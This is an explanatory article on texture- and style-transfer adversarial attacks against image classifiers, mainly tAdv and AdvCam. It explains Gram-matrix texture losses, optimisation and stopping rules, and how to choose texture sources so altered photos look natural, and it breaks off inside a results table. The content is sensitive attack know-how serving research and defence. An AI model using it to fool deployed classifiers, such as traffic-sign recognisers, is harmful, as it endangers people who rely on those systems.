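# Texture-transfer and style-transfer attacks on image classifiers

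## What is a texture attack on an image classifier?

A texture attack makes an image classifier, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories, mislabel a picture by giving it the surface pattern of another image. In one example from *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) add some of the texture from a photograph of a nautilus, a sea animal with a coiled shell, to a photograph of a beacon. The classifier's top label becomes "nautilus", but people still see a beacon, and the best versions pass for ordinary photographs.

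Bhattad and colleagues named their method tAdv. A year later, *Adversarial Camouflage* (Duan, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduced the other founding method, AdvCam. With AdvCam, an attacker repaints part of a picture in a chosen style, for example to make a stop sign look stained.

Both methods need two images, and unfortunately the two papers use "target image" for opposite ones. In the tAdv paper the target image supplies the texture, while in the AdvCam paper it is the picture that the attacker alters. Clearer names are *victim image* for the picture that the attacker alters and *texture source* for the picture that supplies the texture or style. (Much of the literature also speaks of a "victim model", meaning the classifier under attack, which is a different thing again.)

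### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier takes pixel values and returns a probability for every label on a fixed list. The label with the highest probability is its prediction. For networks trained on ImageNet, the photo collection used in most experiments on these attacks, the list usually has 1,000 labels. ResNet-50, the network that Bhattad and colleagues attacked most, labels about 76% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. They started only from pictures that the model already labelled correctly, so that its ordinary errors wouldn't count as successful attacks.

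An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model misjudges it while people still see the original content. The name comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who set the task up as a search. Take an image x and a wrong label l. Find the smallest change r for which the classifier f gives f(x + r) = l, with all pixel values staying in the valid range. That problem is hard to solve exactly, so they minimised a sum instead:

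c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is small when the network gives the wrong label a high probability, and the weight c sets how much the size of the change matters. Many later attacks keep both parts, a term that pushes the classifier towards an error and a term that keeps the picture acceptable. Texture attacks replace the second term with a measure of how well the picture matches a texture, instead of how far the pixels moved.

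Szegedy and colleagues found such changes for every network they studied, and the changes were hard to see. They were also far more effective than random noise. On small images of handwritten digits, a classifier still got 51% right under random noise heavy enough to leave the digits barely readable, while adversarial changes around a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed this to the largely linear way in which networks add up their inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 values, and if each one moves very slightly in the direction that favours the wrong label, the combined effect is large.

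### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

The beacon picture comes from a *targeted* attack, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. That label, here "nautilus", is the *target class*. An *untargeted* attack accepts any wrong label, which is usually much easier. Bhattad and colleagues tried an older attack that randomly shifts an image's hue and saturation, and it had some success untargeted but produced the chosen label only 1.2% of the time. An attack's success rate therefore means little unless one knows whether the attack was targeted.

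Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker can use the model's gradients, which give, for every pixel, the direction of change that most raises the probability of an error. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can't use the gradients. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred attacks, distinguishes three kinds of black-box attack. The attacker can query the model and read its output scores, query it and read only the top label, or compute the attack on a different model, the *surrogate*, without querying the target. The third kind depends on *transfer*, the success of an adversarial example on a model other than the surrogate.

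Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed transfer in 2013, even between networks trained on separate halves of a dataset. Transfer can also be very weak. Wang and colleagues ran a basic noise attack on ResNet-50 and got errors on 99.6% of the images. The same altered images produced errors 36.5% of the time on VGG-16, another convolutional network, and 7.5% of the time on a vision transformer, which has a quite different design. Even 7.5% probably overstates the transfer. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with no attack, a vision transformer mislabels 8.9% of the standard set of 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Wang and colleagues used. The two teams may have used different versions of the network, but it looks as if nothing transferred.

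### Why researchers dropped the size limit

Most early attacks kept the change below a fixed size in some Lp norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. A common rule allows each value to move by at most 16 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Such a rule is convenient because a computer can check it, so nobody has to ask people whether the picture still shows the same thing.

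Pixel distance is a poor guide to what people notice. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, observed that two images can look alike without being close in an Lp norm. The standard example, also used in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022), is a slight rotation, which people hardly see even though it changes nearly every pixel. The 2022 paper also gives examples of small changes in distance that are easy to see, such as removing a few important edges. According to *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), closeness in these norms may be neither necessary nor sufficient for similarity. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, collected people's ratings of adversarial images,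 concluded that Lp norms do not correlate with human judgment, and tested fifteen other measures as replacements.

Bhattad and colleagues tested how realistic texture-attacked pictures look by showing online workers an altered picture and its original for three seconds and asking which was the realistic one. A score of 0.5 means people chose the altered picture half the time, as they would by guessing. The comparison attack, BIM, adds noise in small repeated steps, and cAdv is the same team's colour attack. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

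| Attack | L-infinity | L2 | Share choosing the altered picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, small limit | 0.051 | 0.030 | 0.497 |
| BIM, looser limit | 0.21 | 0.118 | 0.355 |
| BIM, loosest limit | 0.347 | 0.119 | 0.332 |
| tAdv, least texture | 0.198 | 0.041 | 0.433 |
| tAdv, most texture | 0.315 | 0.080 | 0.406 |
| cAdv, strongest colour change listed | 0.489 | 0.098 | 0.437 |

When the largest pixel change was about 0.2 for both attacks, people accepted tAdv's texture far more readily than BIM's noise, so L-infinity distance is clearly a poor measure of what people notice. The case against L2 distance is weaker than the paper suggests. At that same L-infinity size, tAdv's L2 distance is only about a third of BIM's, and across the noise and texture results, acceptance falls steadily as L2 distance grows. Only the colour attack breaks this pattern, with more than twice the L2 distance of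 the lightest tAdv setting but practically the same acceptance score.

The other argument concerns defences. The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples to the training data. A model trained on small pixel changes may still fail on other changes, and *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) gives small rotations as an example. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues trained networks against L-infinity noise and tested them on six other attacks, including warping, artificial fog and artificial snow. A score of 100 means a network does as well as the best model trained against that attack. Ordinary training scored an average of 14 on the six attacks, and moderate L-infinity training raised this to 42. Training against noise eight times larger raised the score on L-infinity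 attacks from 72 to 88, but the average on the other six fell to 32.

None of those six attacks copies a texture, and the evidence for texture is mixed. Bhattad and colleagues computed attacks on ResNet-50 and tested the images against several defences. JPEG compression removes much fine noise, and after it about a third of the tAdv images still caused errors, compared with only about 12% of the images from two standard noise attacks. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-152, however, only 2–7% of the tAdv images caused errors, compared with 11–22% against an ordinary ResNet-152. The low rate on the ordinary network means that part of the failure is weak transfer, and the test did not include attacks computed directly on the defended model. Still, it would be wrong to say that training on small changes leaves a model open to texture attacks in general.

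*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) also makes the more practical point that a real attacker has no reason to obey a size limit. Kang and colleagues mention online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of adverts.

An *unrestricted attack* has no fixed limit on how far pixel values may move; the result must only look natural. Researchers have not always agreed on that last part. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people evaluate such images, lists four properties that earlier work took for granted:

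- no Lp limit defines the change;
- a person would give the altered picture the same label as the original;
- the model labelled the original correctly and gets the altered version wrong;
- a person who sees the altered picture on its own does not take it for a modified one.

The 2021 organisers, by contrast, wrote of "large and visible modifications". Brown and colleagues proposed a contest with no original picture. Attackers could submit any image that every human judge called a bird, or every judge called a bicycle, and a single confident mistake by the classifier would break the defence. Texture attacks belong with the stricter definition. Their appeal is that a large change might pass unnoticed. Only people can judge whether it does, so these attacks again require the human judges that Lp limits had made unnecessary.

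### Texture, shape and colour

Texture is the fine pattern that repeats across a surface, such as the weave of a cloth or the grain of wood. One patch looks much like the next, so the exact position of each thread does not matter. Shape, by contrast, is the outline of a thing and the arrangement of its parts, so it changes when the parts move. Colour is the hue and strength of the light at each point, and it can change without altering the pattern or outline.

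Jiang and colleagues sort earlier unrestricted attacks by whether they change shape, colour or texture. Shape attacks bend the image slightly, and colour attacks alter hue or saturation. In one of Bhattad and colleagues' colour experiments, the attack turned a grey road blue, and the classifier labelled the car on it as a tench (a fish). Texture attacks change the surface pattern and are meant to preserve the outline.

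Texture attacks and colour attacks overlap somewhat. Duan and colleagues use the word *style* for colour and texture together, as opposed to structure, so an attack that copies a style usually copies some colour too. The usual numerical description of texture, the Gram matrix (a record of which visual features are active together, regardless of their location), also captures colour when computed on a colour image.

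### From copying patches to attacking classifiers

Texture transfer began in computer graphics. In 2001 Alexei Efros and William Freeman published image quilting, which builds a texture by fitting together patches cut from a source image. It can also apply that texture to a second picture. Duan and colleagues note that methods of this kind cannot handle complex styles because they only rearrange existing pixels.

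In 2015, Leon Gatys, Alexander Ecker and Matthias Bethge described a texture by statistics of the activity inside a trained neural network and generated new images with the same statistics. In 2016 they added a second measure that preserves the content of a photograph. The result was neural style transfer, best known for making photographs look like paintings. An attacker could now copy a texture by following gradients, and people were already computing adversarial examples the same way.

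In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that networks trained on ImageNet tend to rely on texture when they classify images, which made texture an obvious target for attacks. Bhattad and colleagues first posted one such attack, tAdv, in 2019. It adds a push towards the wrong label to a texture-matching procedure and stops before the photograph starts to look like a painting. AdvCam, introduced by Duan and colleagues in 2020, keeps more of the style-transfer method and lets the attacker confine the change to a chosen region. It was designed for printed objects as well as digital files.

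Attacks that use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, now transfer best to models other than the surrogate. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, the best diffusion-based attack succeeded on those models more than three times as often as tAdv. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that all five diffusion-based transfer attacks in their test beat three older methods, which did not include tAdv, and that an attacker who can query the target model does even better.

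## How can texture be measured and copied?

To copy a texture by gradient descent, an attacker needs a loss that decreases as the victim image's texture gets closer to the source's. Pixel distance doesn't work, because shifting a photograph of woven cloth sideways by half a thread changes many pixel values but not the texture. tAdv and AdvCam instead build on the network statistics that Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) introduced in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*.

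### Feature maps

The network is VGG-19, trained to recognise objects in photographs. It has 16 convolutional layers, each with a set of filters. A filter computes a weighted sum of the values in a window of 3 by 3 positions and sets negative results to zero. It repeats this with the same weights at every position, producing a new picture, called a *feature map*, that is bright wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Early filters respond to simple patterns such as edges and colours. Pooling steps between groups of layers halve the width and height of the maps, so later filters cover larger patches of the photograph and respond to more complicated patterns.

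Each feature map is also called a channel. For a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, the first layer has 64 channels with 50,176 positions each, and the last has 512 channels with 196 positions each. All the maps in a layer can be written as one table F, where F_ik is the activity of channel i at position k.

### The Gram matrix

The *Gram matrix* of a layer has one entry for every pair of channels:

G_ij = Σ_k F_ik · F_jk

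Each entry is the product of the two channels' activities at each position, summed over all positions. It is large if both channels tend to be strongly active in the same places, but it doesn't depend on where those places are.

Suppose that channel 1 responds to stripes and channel 2 to the colour red, and that the picture has just four positions.

| | Channel 1 (stripes) | Channel 2 (red) | Gram matrix |
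|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | [[2, 0], [0, 2]] |
| Picture B | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | [[2, 2], [2, 2]] |

In picture A the stripes and the red areas never coincide, while in picture B the stripes are red, so the two off-diagonal entries of the Gram matrix are 0 for A and 2 for B. The squared distance between the matrices, the sum of the squared differences between their entries, is 0 + 4 + 4 + 0 = 8. Each channel has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25 in both pictures, so these simpler statistics cannot be used to tell the pictures apart. Shuffling the four positions of either picture, with both channels moved together, changes where the stripes are but leaves the Gram matrix the same, because the same products go into each sum.

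Gram matrices keep some spatial information because each activity describes a small patch of the image. When Gatys and colleagues matched the Gram matrices of an ordinary photograph rather than a texture, the new image kept local pieces of the scene but scrambled their arrangement. The pieces were larger when they also matched deeper layers.

Different features can also produce the same Gram matrix. Johnson, Alahi and Fei-Fei (2016), in *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, describe the matrix as proportional to an *uncentred* covariance, meaning that the channel averages aren't subtracted first. A channel with activities (1, 1, 1, 1) therefore gets the same diagonal entry, 4, as a channel with activities (2, 0, 0, 0), although the first is uniform and the second has a single spike. *Style is a Distribution of Features* (2020) points out that reversing the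 sign of every feature also leaves the matrix unchanged. The same paper reports that style transfer works much worse with a version of VGG-19 that uses batch normalisation, a step that centres each feature around zero. It suggests this is because the features of the two images are then more likely to have opposite signs, a difference the Gram matrix doesn't capture.

### From a measure to a picture

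The texture loss compares the Gram matrix G of the altered image with the Gram matrix A of the texture source. For a layer l with N channels and M positions, it is

E_l = 1/(4N²M²) · Σ_ij (G_ij − A_ij)²

In the example, N is 2 and M is 4, so the loss is 8/256, or about 0.03. The full texture loss is a weighted sum over several layers. Researchers scale it in slightly different ways, but *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) still uses the same method and changes only the layer weighting.

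To generate a new texture, Gatys and colleagues started from an image of random noise. They ran it through VGG-19, computed the loss and used back-propagation to find how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss. Back-propagation normally supplies the gradients for training a network's weights, but here the weights stayed fixed. Gradient descent then moves every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats. They used a variant, L-BFGS, which chooses better steps by estimating the curvature of the loss from earlier gradients.

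With only the first layer in the loss, the results looked much like noise. With all layers up to the fourth pooling step, they were almost indistinguishable from many natural textures, although very regular patterns such as brick walls sometimes failed. This full version matched about 852,000 numbers, but matching about 177,000 lost hardly any quality, and even matching 1,024 channel averages produced some recognisable texture.

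In the same paper, Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier to name the object in an ImageNet photograph using only the Gram matrix of VGG-19's last pooling layer. The correct label was among its top five guesses 87.7% of the time, compared with 88.6% for VGG-19 itself. The Gram matrix therefore keeps nearly all the information needed to name the object, even though it discards the overall layout. An attacker who copies the Gram matrices of a nautilus may thus copy much of the evidence for the label "nautilus", although the experiment doesn't show that VGG-19 itself relies on that evidence.

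### Keeping the content

The texture loss alone would turn the victim image into something like wallpaper. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2016), in *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, therefore added a content loss, which compares the features F of the altered image with the features P of the original at each position:

L_content = ½ Σ_ik (F_ik − P_ik)²

Moving an object changes the content loss even if it leaves the Gram matrices unchanged. The result depends heavily on which layer is used to compute this loss. When Gatys and colleagues used an early layer (conv2_2), the loss preserved so much fine detail that the painting's texture looked simply blended over the photograph. With a deeper layer (conv4_2), edges and colours could change to fit the painting while the scene stayed recognisable.

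The total objective for style transfer is

L_total = α · L_content + β · L_texture

Usually no image satisfies both terms perfectly, so the ratio α/β sets the balance between them. At 1/10,000 the output was a textured version of the painting with hardly any of the photograph left, and at 1/10 it was clearly the photograph with only a little of the style. These ratios look extreme partly because the two losses have different scales. An attacker adds a third term, the adversarial loss, whose gradient comes from the classifier under attack.

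Style transfer often leaves some fine noise in the picture. In an imitation Van Gogh this barely matters, but Gatys and colleagues found it more noticeable when both inputs were photographs, which is the usual situation in a texture attack. One remedy is a smoothness term called *total variation*, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used this form:

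TV(x) = Σ_ij [(x_i,j+1 − x_i,j)² + (x_i+1,j − x_i,j)²]^(b/2)

Here x_i,j is the pixel in row i and column j, and the exponent b determines how heavily the term penalises sharp edges. Suppose brightness rises by 10 along a row of pixels. With b = 1, the rise adds 10 to the term whether it happens in one jump or in ten equal steps. The term therefore penalises sharp edges no more than gradual ones, but Mahendran and Vedaldi got isolated spikes in their images. With b = 2, one jump adds 100 and ten equal steps add 10 in total, so the optimiser spreads changes out. This removed the spikes but made the edges look washed out.

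The 2016 style-transfer method had no smoothness term. Johnson and colleagues added one when they reimplemented it. They also clipped pixel values to the range from 0 to 255, because the optimisation otherwise tended to push them outside it. AdvCam's combined loss also includes a smoothness term.

### What matching Gram matrices achieves

*Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2017) offers one explanation of why a table of products can capture something as vague as style. It treats each position in a layer as one sample, made up of all the channel activities at that position, so a layer with 196 positions supplies 196 samples. The victim image and the texture source are then two clouds of points, and copying the style means making the victim's cloud resemble the source's.

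Statisticians have a standard measure for the difference between two such clouds, the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). To compute it, apply some function φ to every sample, average the results within each cloud and take the distance between the two averages. The choice of φ determines which differences the measure can detect. In practice one rarely computes φ directly, because the squared distance depends only on the *kernel* k(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y), a measure of similarity between two samples:

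MMD² = average k within cloud 1 + average k within cloud 2 − 2 × average k between the clouds

Li and colleagues showed that the texture loss of a layer equals this quantity divided by 4N² when the kernel is the second-order polynomial k(x, y) = (x·y)². For this kernel, φ(x) is the list of all products x_i·x_j of two channel activities, and the average of x_i·x_j over all positions is the Gram entry G_ij divided by M. Two clouds with the same number of positions therefore have the same average φ exactly when their Gram matrices are equal.

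In the four-position example, the samples of picture A are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and those of picture B are (1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The average kernel value is 0.5 within A, 1 within B and 0.5 between them, so MMD² = 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. Dividing by 4N² = 16 gives 1/32, or about 0.03, which matches the earlier result.

Matching Gram matrices therefore aligns only the second-order statistics of two feature distributions, so it can miss a difference that appears only when three features occur together. Li and colleagues tried several other kernels, which capture other aspects of the distributions. A linear kernel, which compares only channel means, gave results of comparable visual quality with less computation. So did matching each channel's mean and standard deviation, and some later attacks alter only statistics of this kind.

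This seems to contradict the worked example, where the two pictures had the same means and variances. The likely explanation is that a real network has hundreds of channels in several layers. If some deeper channel responds to red stripes as such, its mean alone will separate picture A from picture B. Still, Li and colleagues judged their results by eye, so the evidence supports the claim that means and variances are good enough for paintings, but not that they are equally good.

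### Linking one layer to the next

An ordinary Gram matrix covers one layer, and so roughly one scale of pattern. Yeh and Tang (2018), in *Improved Style Transfer by Respecting Inter-layer Correlations*, noticed that this fails for styles in which small elements form larger ones, such as white dots along long curves. One layer's matrix can record how common the dots are, and a deeper layer's how common the curves are, but neither records that the dots lie on the curves.

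The *cross-layer Gram matrix* fills this gap by pairing channels from two layers. The deeper layer m has fewer positions than layer l, so its maps first need enlarging to the same size, which the arrow denotes:

G_ij^(l,m) = Σ_p f^l_i,p · (↑f^m)_j,p

The entry for channel i of the shallower layer and channel j of the deeper layer is large when both channels are active at the same places, for example where dots and curves appear together. Yeh and Tang usually paired each of five layers with the next, which gives four matrices. These have fewer entries than the five ordinary matrices (434,176 compared with 610,304), yet the textures were more coherent over long distances.

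Those comparisons were visual, whereas *Improving Style Transfer with Calibrated Metrics* (Yeh, Tang and colleagues, 2019) introduced two numerical scores, one for how much style is transferred and one for how well the objects are preserved. Both were fitted to more than 8,000 choices by human viewers. The style score predicted those choices about 87% of the time, and the content score only about 69%. Cross-layer losses generally transferred more style than the ordinary loss. However, with a stronger optimisation procedure, the ordinary loss did nearly as well as the best cross-layer version and preserved content better.

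So part of the advantage may be that the cross-layer loss is easier to minimise. Yeh and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. If the step between two layers is approximated as linear, one can rescale the features and shift their means without changing the ordinary loss (the even and spiky channels above are a simple case of this problem). Large changes to the image may then bring no visible progress. These particular changes would alter the cross-layer loss.

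Anand Bhattad and David Forsyth worked on both that study and tAdv, which uses cross-layer matrices with its own normalisation. Bhattad and colleagues report that these matrices made the adversarial examples look more natural and the amount of texture easier to control. The 2019 study also found that the choice of style image strongly affected every method, so an experimenter can make a method look good by picking styles that suit it.

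### Why VGG, when the target is another network?

The feature extractor and the attacked classifier needn't have anything in common, because VGG-19 measures the texture, the classifier supplies the adversarial loss, and both send gradients back to the same pixels. Bhattad and colleagues used VGG-19 to measure texture while attacking ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and Duan and colleagues state that the extractor can differ from the target. More recently, *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used VGG-19's texture features to make patches that attack four traffic-sign classifiers.

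A network from 2014 works better for style transfer than an ordinary ResNet, even though ResNets classify images more accurately. The ordinary ResNet copies some colours but misses larger patterns such as brush strokes, and the result is noisy.

Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021), in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, traced most of the problem to *residual connections*, which add the input of a block of layers to its output. Activities in a ResNet are never negative at the start of a block, so a high value stays high unless the block produces a large negative correction, and any positive correction raises it further. In deep layers, a few very large values come to dominate the Gram matrix. The texture loss makes this worse by squaring its errors. A 10% error in an entry of 100 adds 100 to the loss, while missing an entry of 1 adds only 1. The optimiser therefore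 reproduces a few dominant patterns and neglects the rest.

They tested this by changing the architecture. Removing the residual connections from a ResNet-50 with random weights greatly improved its style transfer, and adding such connections to a network resembling VGG ruined it. They also improved style transfer without changing the network, by using a softmax function to flatten the activations before computing the loss. In a study with online workers, 83% preferred the results from a trained ResNet with flattening to those without it, and 67% preferred them to the results from ordinary VGG.

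Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, proposed a different explanation. Ordinary classifiers partly rely on features that predict the label but mean nothing to people and can be altered by tiny pixel changes. If the texture loss depends on such features, the optimiser can lower the loss without adding any texture a person would recognise, in effect finding an adversarial example against the texture measure. Nakano replaced an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one, kept the rest of the code the same, and got far better style transfer, though with more artefacts than VGG-19 produced.

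Nakano doubted that this explained VGG's success, because VGG's predictions are only slightly more robust than a ResNet's. In a reply published with the article, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues pointed out that the texture loss mostly uses early layers, and found that VGG's early layers are almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet. They also found that an ordinary ResNet works for the content loss, so the choice of network matters only for the texture loss.

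Both explanations may be partly right, but the case for residual connections is stronger because Wang and colleagues switched the effect on and off in untrained networks by changing the architecture. Gatys and colleagues had concluded in 2015 that trained filters were crucial, after a VGG with random weights failed to produce textures, but later results contradict this. *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) got good textures from a single layer of random filters, and the random VGG in the 2021 experiments transferred style well.

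VGG is thus convenient but not necessary, and it's unclear whether attackers would gain much by replacing it. Flatter activations don't make a network better at measuring visual similarity in general. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (2022) reports that removing residual connections flattened the features of ResNets but did not bring their similarity scores closer to human judgments. The workers who preferred the flattened ResNet's results were choosing the picture that looked more like the style image, whereas an attacker needs one that still looks like a photograph.

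## How does tAdv work?

tAdv changes the pixels of a photograph directly and leaves the weights of every network alone. To make a classifier call a beacon a nautilus, the attacker chooses "nautilus" as the target class and then picks a texture source, usually a photograph of a nautilus. The altered picture starts out as an exact copy of the beacon photograph. An optimiser then adjusts its pixels to reduce a weighted sum, which Bhattad and colleagues define as

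L = α · L_texture + β · L_adv

The texture loss compares cross-layer Gram matrices of the altered picture with those of the texture source. The adversarial loss is the cross-entropy towards the target class, here "nautilus". It equals −log p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to that class, and falls from about 6.9 at p = 0.001 to about 0.1 at p = 0.9.

For their main results, Bhattad and colleagues set α to 250 and β to 0.001. The two losses have different scales, so this ratio means little by itself, but the researchers chose the weights so that most of the gradient came from the texture loss. The optimiser therefore adds mostly texture. The adversarial loss shifts that texture towards a version that the classifier mislabels, and they report that it helps to produce the error without making the picture look painted. In a noise attack, by contrast, the classifier's gradient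 determines the direction of every change.

### Choosing a texture source

Bhattad and colleagues compared three ways to pick the texture source: any image, any image of the target class, or the target-class image closest to the victim image in feature space. They show the beacon altered with each kind of source at four texture weights, from 250 to 1,000. The classifier labels every version "nautilus". The changes are plain to see when the source is an arbitrary image and less obvious when it is an arbitrary nautilus, though artefacts still build up as the texture weight rises. With the nearest nautilus, the pictures look like ordinary photographs.

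The nearest image works best because the optimiser has the least to change. The texture loss is a sum of squared differences between Gram matrix entries, so its gradient shrinks as the differences shrink. Bhattad and colleagues reason that a close neighbour already has similar feature statistics, which makes the remaining differences easier to remove.

The background probably matters too. A Gram matrix sums over every position in the picture, so the source's texture includes whatever is behind the shell. If the source showed a nautilus on a patterned tablecloth, optimisation would push the beacon image towards the tablecloth's pattern as well. A nautilus in plain blue water would be a much better match for a beacon against a plain blue sky.

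The Gram matrix also does not record where a pattern belongs. Novak and Nikulin (2016), in *Improving the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, found that ordinary style transfer often puts unexpected patterns in areas that should keep a uniform colour. They attributed this to the many zero entries in a typical Gram matrix. A zero can mean that both features are absent, that only one is present, or that both are present but never in the same place, so the optimiser can satisfy it in several ways. tAdv has no mask to keep texture out of areas such as the sky, where a pattern is an obvious fault in a photograph. A texture source with large smooth areas should reduce the problem.

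It is less clear why an arbitrary nautilus image should work better as a texture source than an arbitrary image of any class. Bhattad and colleagues explain only that the texture then comes from the target class. If nautilus texture itself raises the probability of "nautilus", reducing the texture loss would also tend to reduce the adversarial loss. Testing this would require adding the texture without optimizing the adversarial loss.

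An attacker who wants the nearest image needs a collection of target-class photographs to search. These are easy to get for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and a larger collection should give a closer match.

### The texture loss in full

tAdv measures texture at five layers of VGG-19, called R11, R21, R31, R41 and R51. R11 is the output of the first convolution in the first group of layers, after negative values have become zero, and R51 is the corresponding output in the fifth group. Each layer forms a pair with the next one down. Writing v for the altered victim image and s for the texture source, the loss is

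L_texture = Σ_(m,n) c_n · Σ_ij [G_ij^(m,n)(v) − G_ij^(m,n)(s)]² / std(G^(m,n)(v))

The outer sum runs over the four pairs of layers, where n is the deeper layer of each pair. The inner sum runs over all pairs of channels, one from each layer. The constant c_n depends on the number of channels in layer n.

The sizes of the matrices follow from the architecture of VGG-19. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels they are:

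| Layer pair | Positions in each sum | Entries in the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| R11 and R21 | 50,176 | 64 × 128 = 8,192 |
| R21 and R31 | 12,544 | 128 × 256 = 32,768 |
| R31 and R41 | 3,136 | 256 × 512 = 131,072 |
| R41 and R51 | 784 | 512 × 512 = 262,144 |

The deeper map in each pair is half as wide and half as tall as the shallower one, so enlarging it spreads each of its values over about four positions.

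Novak and Nikulin had already tried cross-layer matrices in 2016. They linked each of VGG-19's 16 convolutional layers to the one before it, and style transfer improved in most cases. Linking layers that were far apart gave poor results. Yeh and Tang later got slightly better pictures by using every pair of their five layers, so the restriction to neighbours may be more convenient than necessary. They also found that cross-layer matrices removed the need to tune a separate weight for each layer. An attacker can therefore control the amount of texture with α alone.

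The division by the standard deviation is new in tAdv. A single matrix entry has no spread, so the divisor is presumably the standard deviation of all the entries in a matrix, which gives one divisor for each pair of layers. If the entries for one pair are ten times as large as those for another in both images, the squared differences are a hundred times as large, and without the division that pair would almost completely determine the result. Its standard deviation is also ten times as large, so after the division it counts ten times as much instead of a hundred. Dividing by the variance would have removed the imbalance.

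Bhattad and colleagues describe the division as a constraint on the variation in the victim's Gram matrices. They say it helps to control the transformation and keeps the picture from turning into an artwork. It could help with control because the divisor varies across pictures and pairs of layers, whereas an attacker could cancel a constant divisor by raising α. A victim image with widely varying Gram entries gets a weaker push for the same gap, so one value of α can suit many different photographs.

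It is harder to see how the division would keep the result from looking like an artwork. With or without it, the loss reaches zero only when the two images have identical Gram matrices. So the division can slow the change or spread it more evenly over the layers, but it can't limit how far the change goes.

### What keeps the beacon in the picture

tAdv leaves out the content loss of ordinary style transfer. Once the optimiser has taken its first step, no part of the objective refers to the original photograph of the beacon.

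The texture source itself is a much better solution to the objective than any altered beacon. A copy of the nautilus photograph has zero texture loss, and its adversarial loss is small as long as the classifier recognises the nautilus. An optimiser that ran for long enough could therefore erase the beacon completely. The attacker wants an image from near the start of the optimisation, so tAdv depends on where the optimiser starts and how soon it stops.

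tAdv starts from the victim image instead of the random noise usually used in texture synthesis. Unlike noise, the victim image already contains the beacon, so the optimiser would have to remove it.

Style-transfer researchers have reached different conclusions about how much the starting point matters. In *Exploring the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, Nikulin and Novak (2016) ran 500 iterations of L-BFGS, the optimiser that tAdv also uses, separately from the photograph, the painting and noise. Starting from the photograph preserved most of its content, while starting from the painting caused some of the painting's objects to appear in the result. They concluded that the starting point had a "tremendous influence". Gatys and colleagues had tried the same three starting points and saw only a slight bias towards the layout of the starting image. But both teams kept the content loss, which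 draws every run back towards the same photograph. Without it, the starting point should matter much more than in either experiment.

Bhattad and colleagues stop the optimiser in one of two ways. The simpler version runs one round of 14 small L-BFGS steps, whatever the classifier's output. The longer version runs up to three rounds of 14 steps, stopping early if the probability of the target class exceeds 0.9 at the end of a round. Even 42 steps are few compared with the 500 iterations that Nikulin and Novak used for an imitation painting.

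A threshold of 0.9 makes sense because the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as p, the classifier's probability for the target class, rises. Its size with respect to the raw score for that class is 1 − p, so the push towards "nautilus" is strongest when p is close to zero and falls to about a tenth of that at p = 0.9. The push from the texture loss doesn't depend on p, so steps beyond 0.9 would mostly add visible texture to a picture that already fools the classifier.

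Cross-layer matrices might also help preserve outlines, but the evidence conflicts. Yeh and Tang thought that they preserved prominent boundaries better than ordinary Gram matrices did, but when Yeh and colleagues later measured content preservation, the best version of the ordinary loss did better. Both studies also used a content loss, so neither shows the effect of the matrices alone.

None of this guarantees a natural picture. Bhattad and colleagues call the attack sensitive and warn that it produces artistic images if the attacker doesn't control it well. A fixed number of steps is a crude control, because 14 steps may be too many for one photograph and too few for another. A content loss would tie the result to the original more directly, but it would add another weight to tune and a third gradient competing with the other two.

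### Success on the attacked models

For the main experiment, Bhattad and colleagues took ImageNet photographs at random from ten clearly different classes and kept only those that the classifier labelled correctly. They ran targeted white-box attacks on three pretrained networks. With α = 250, β = 0.001 and a single round of 14 steps, the success rates were:

| Attacked network | Targeted success |
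|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97.99% |
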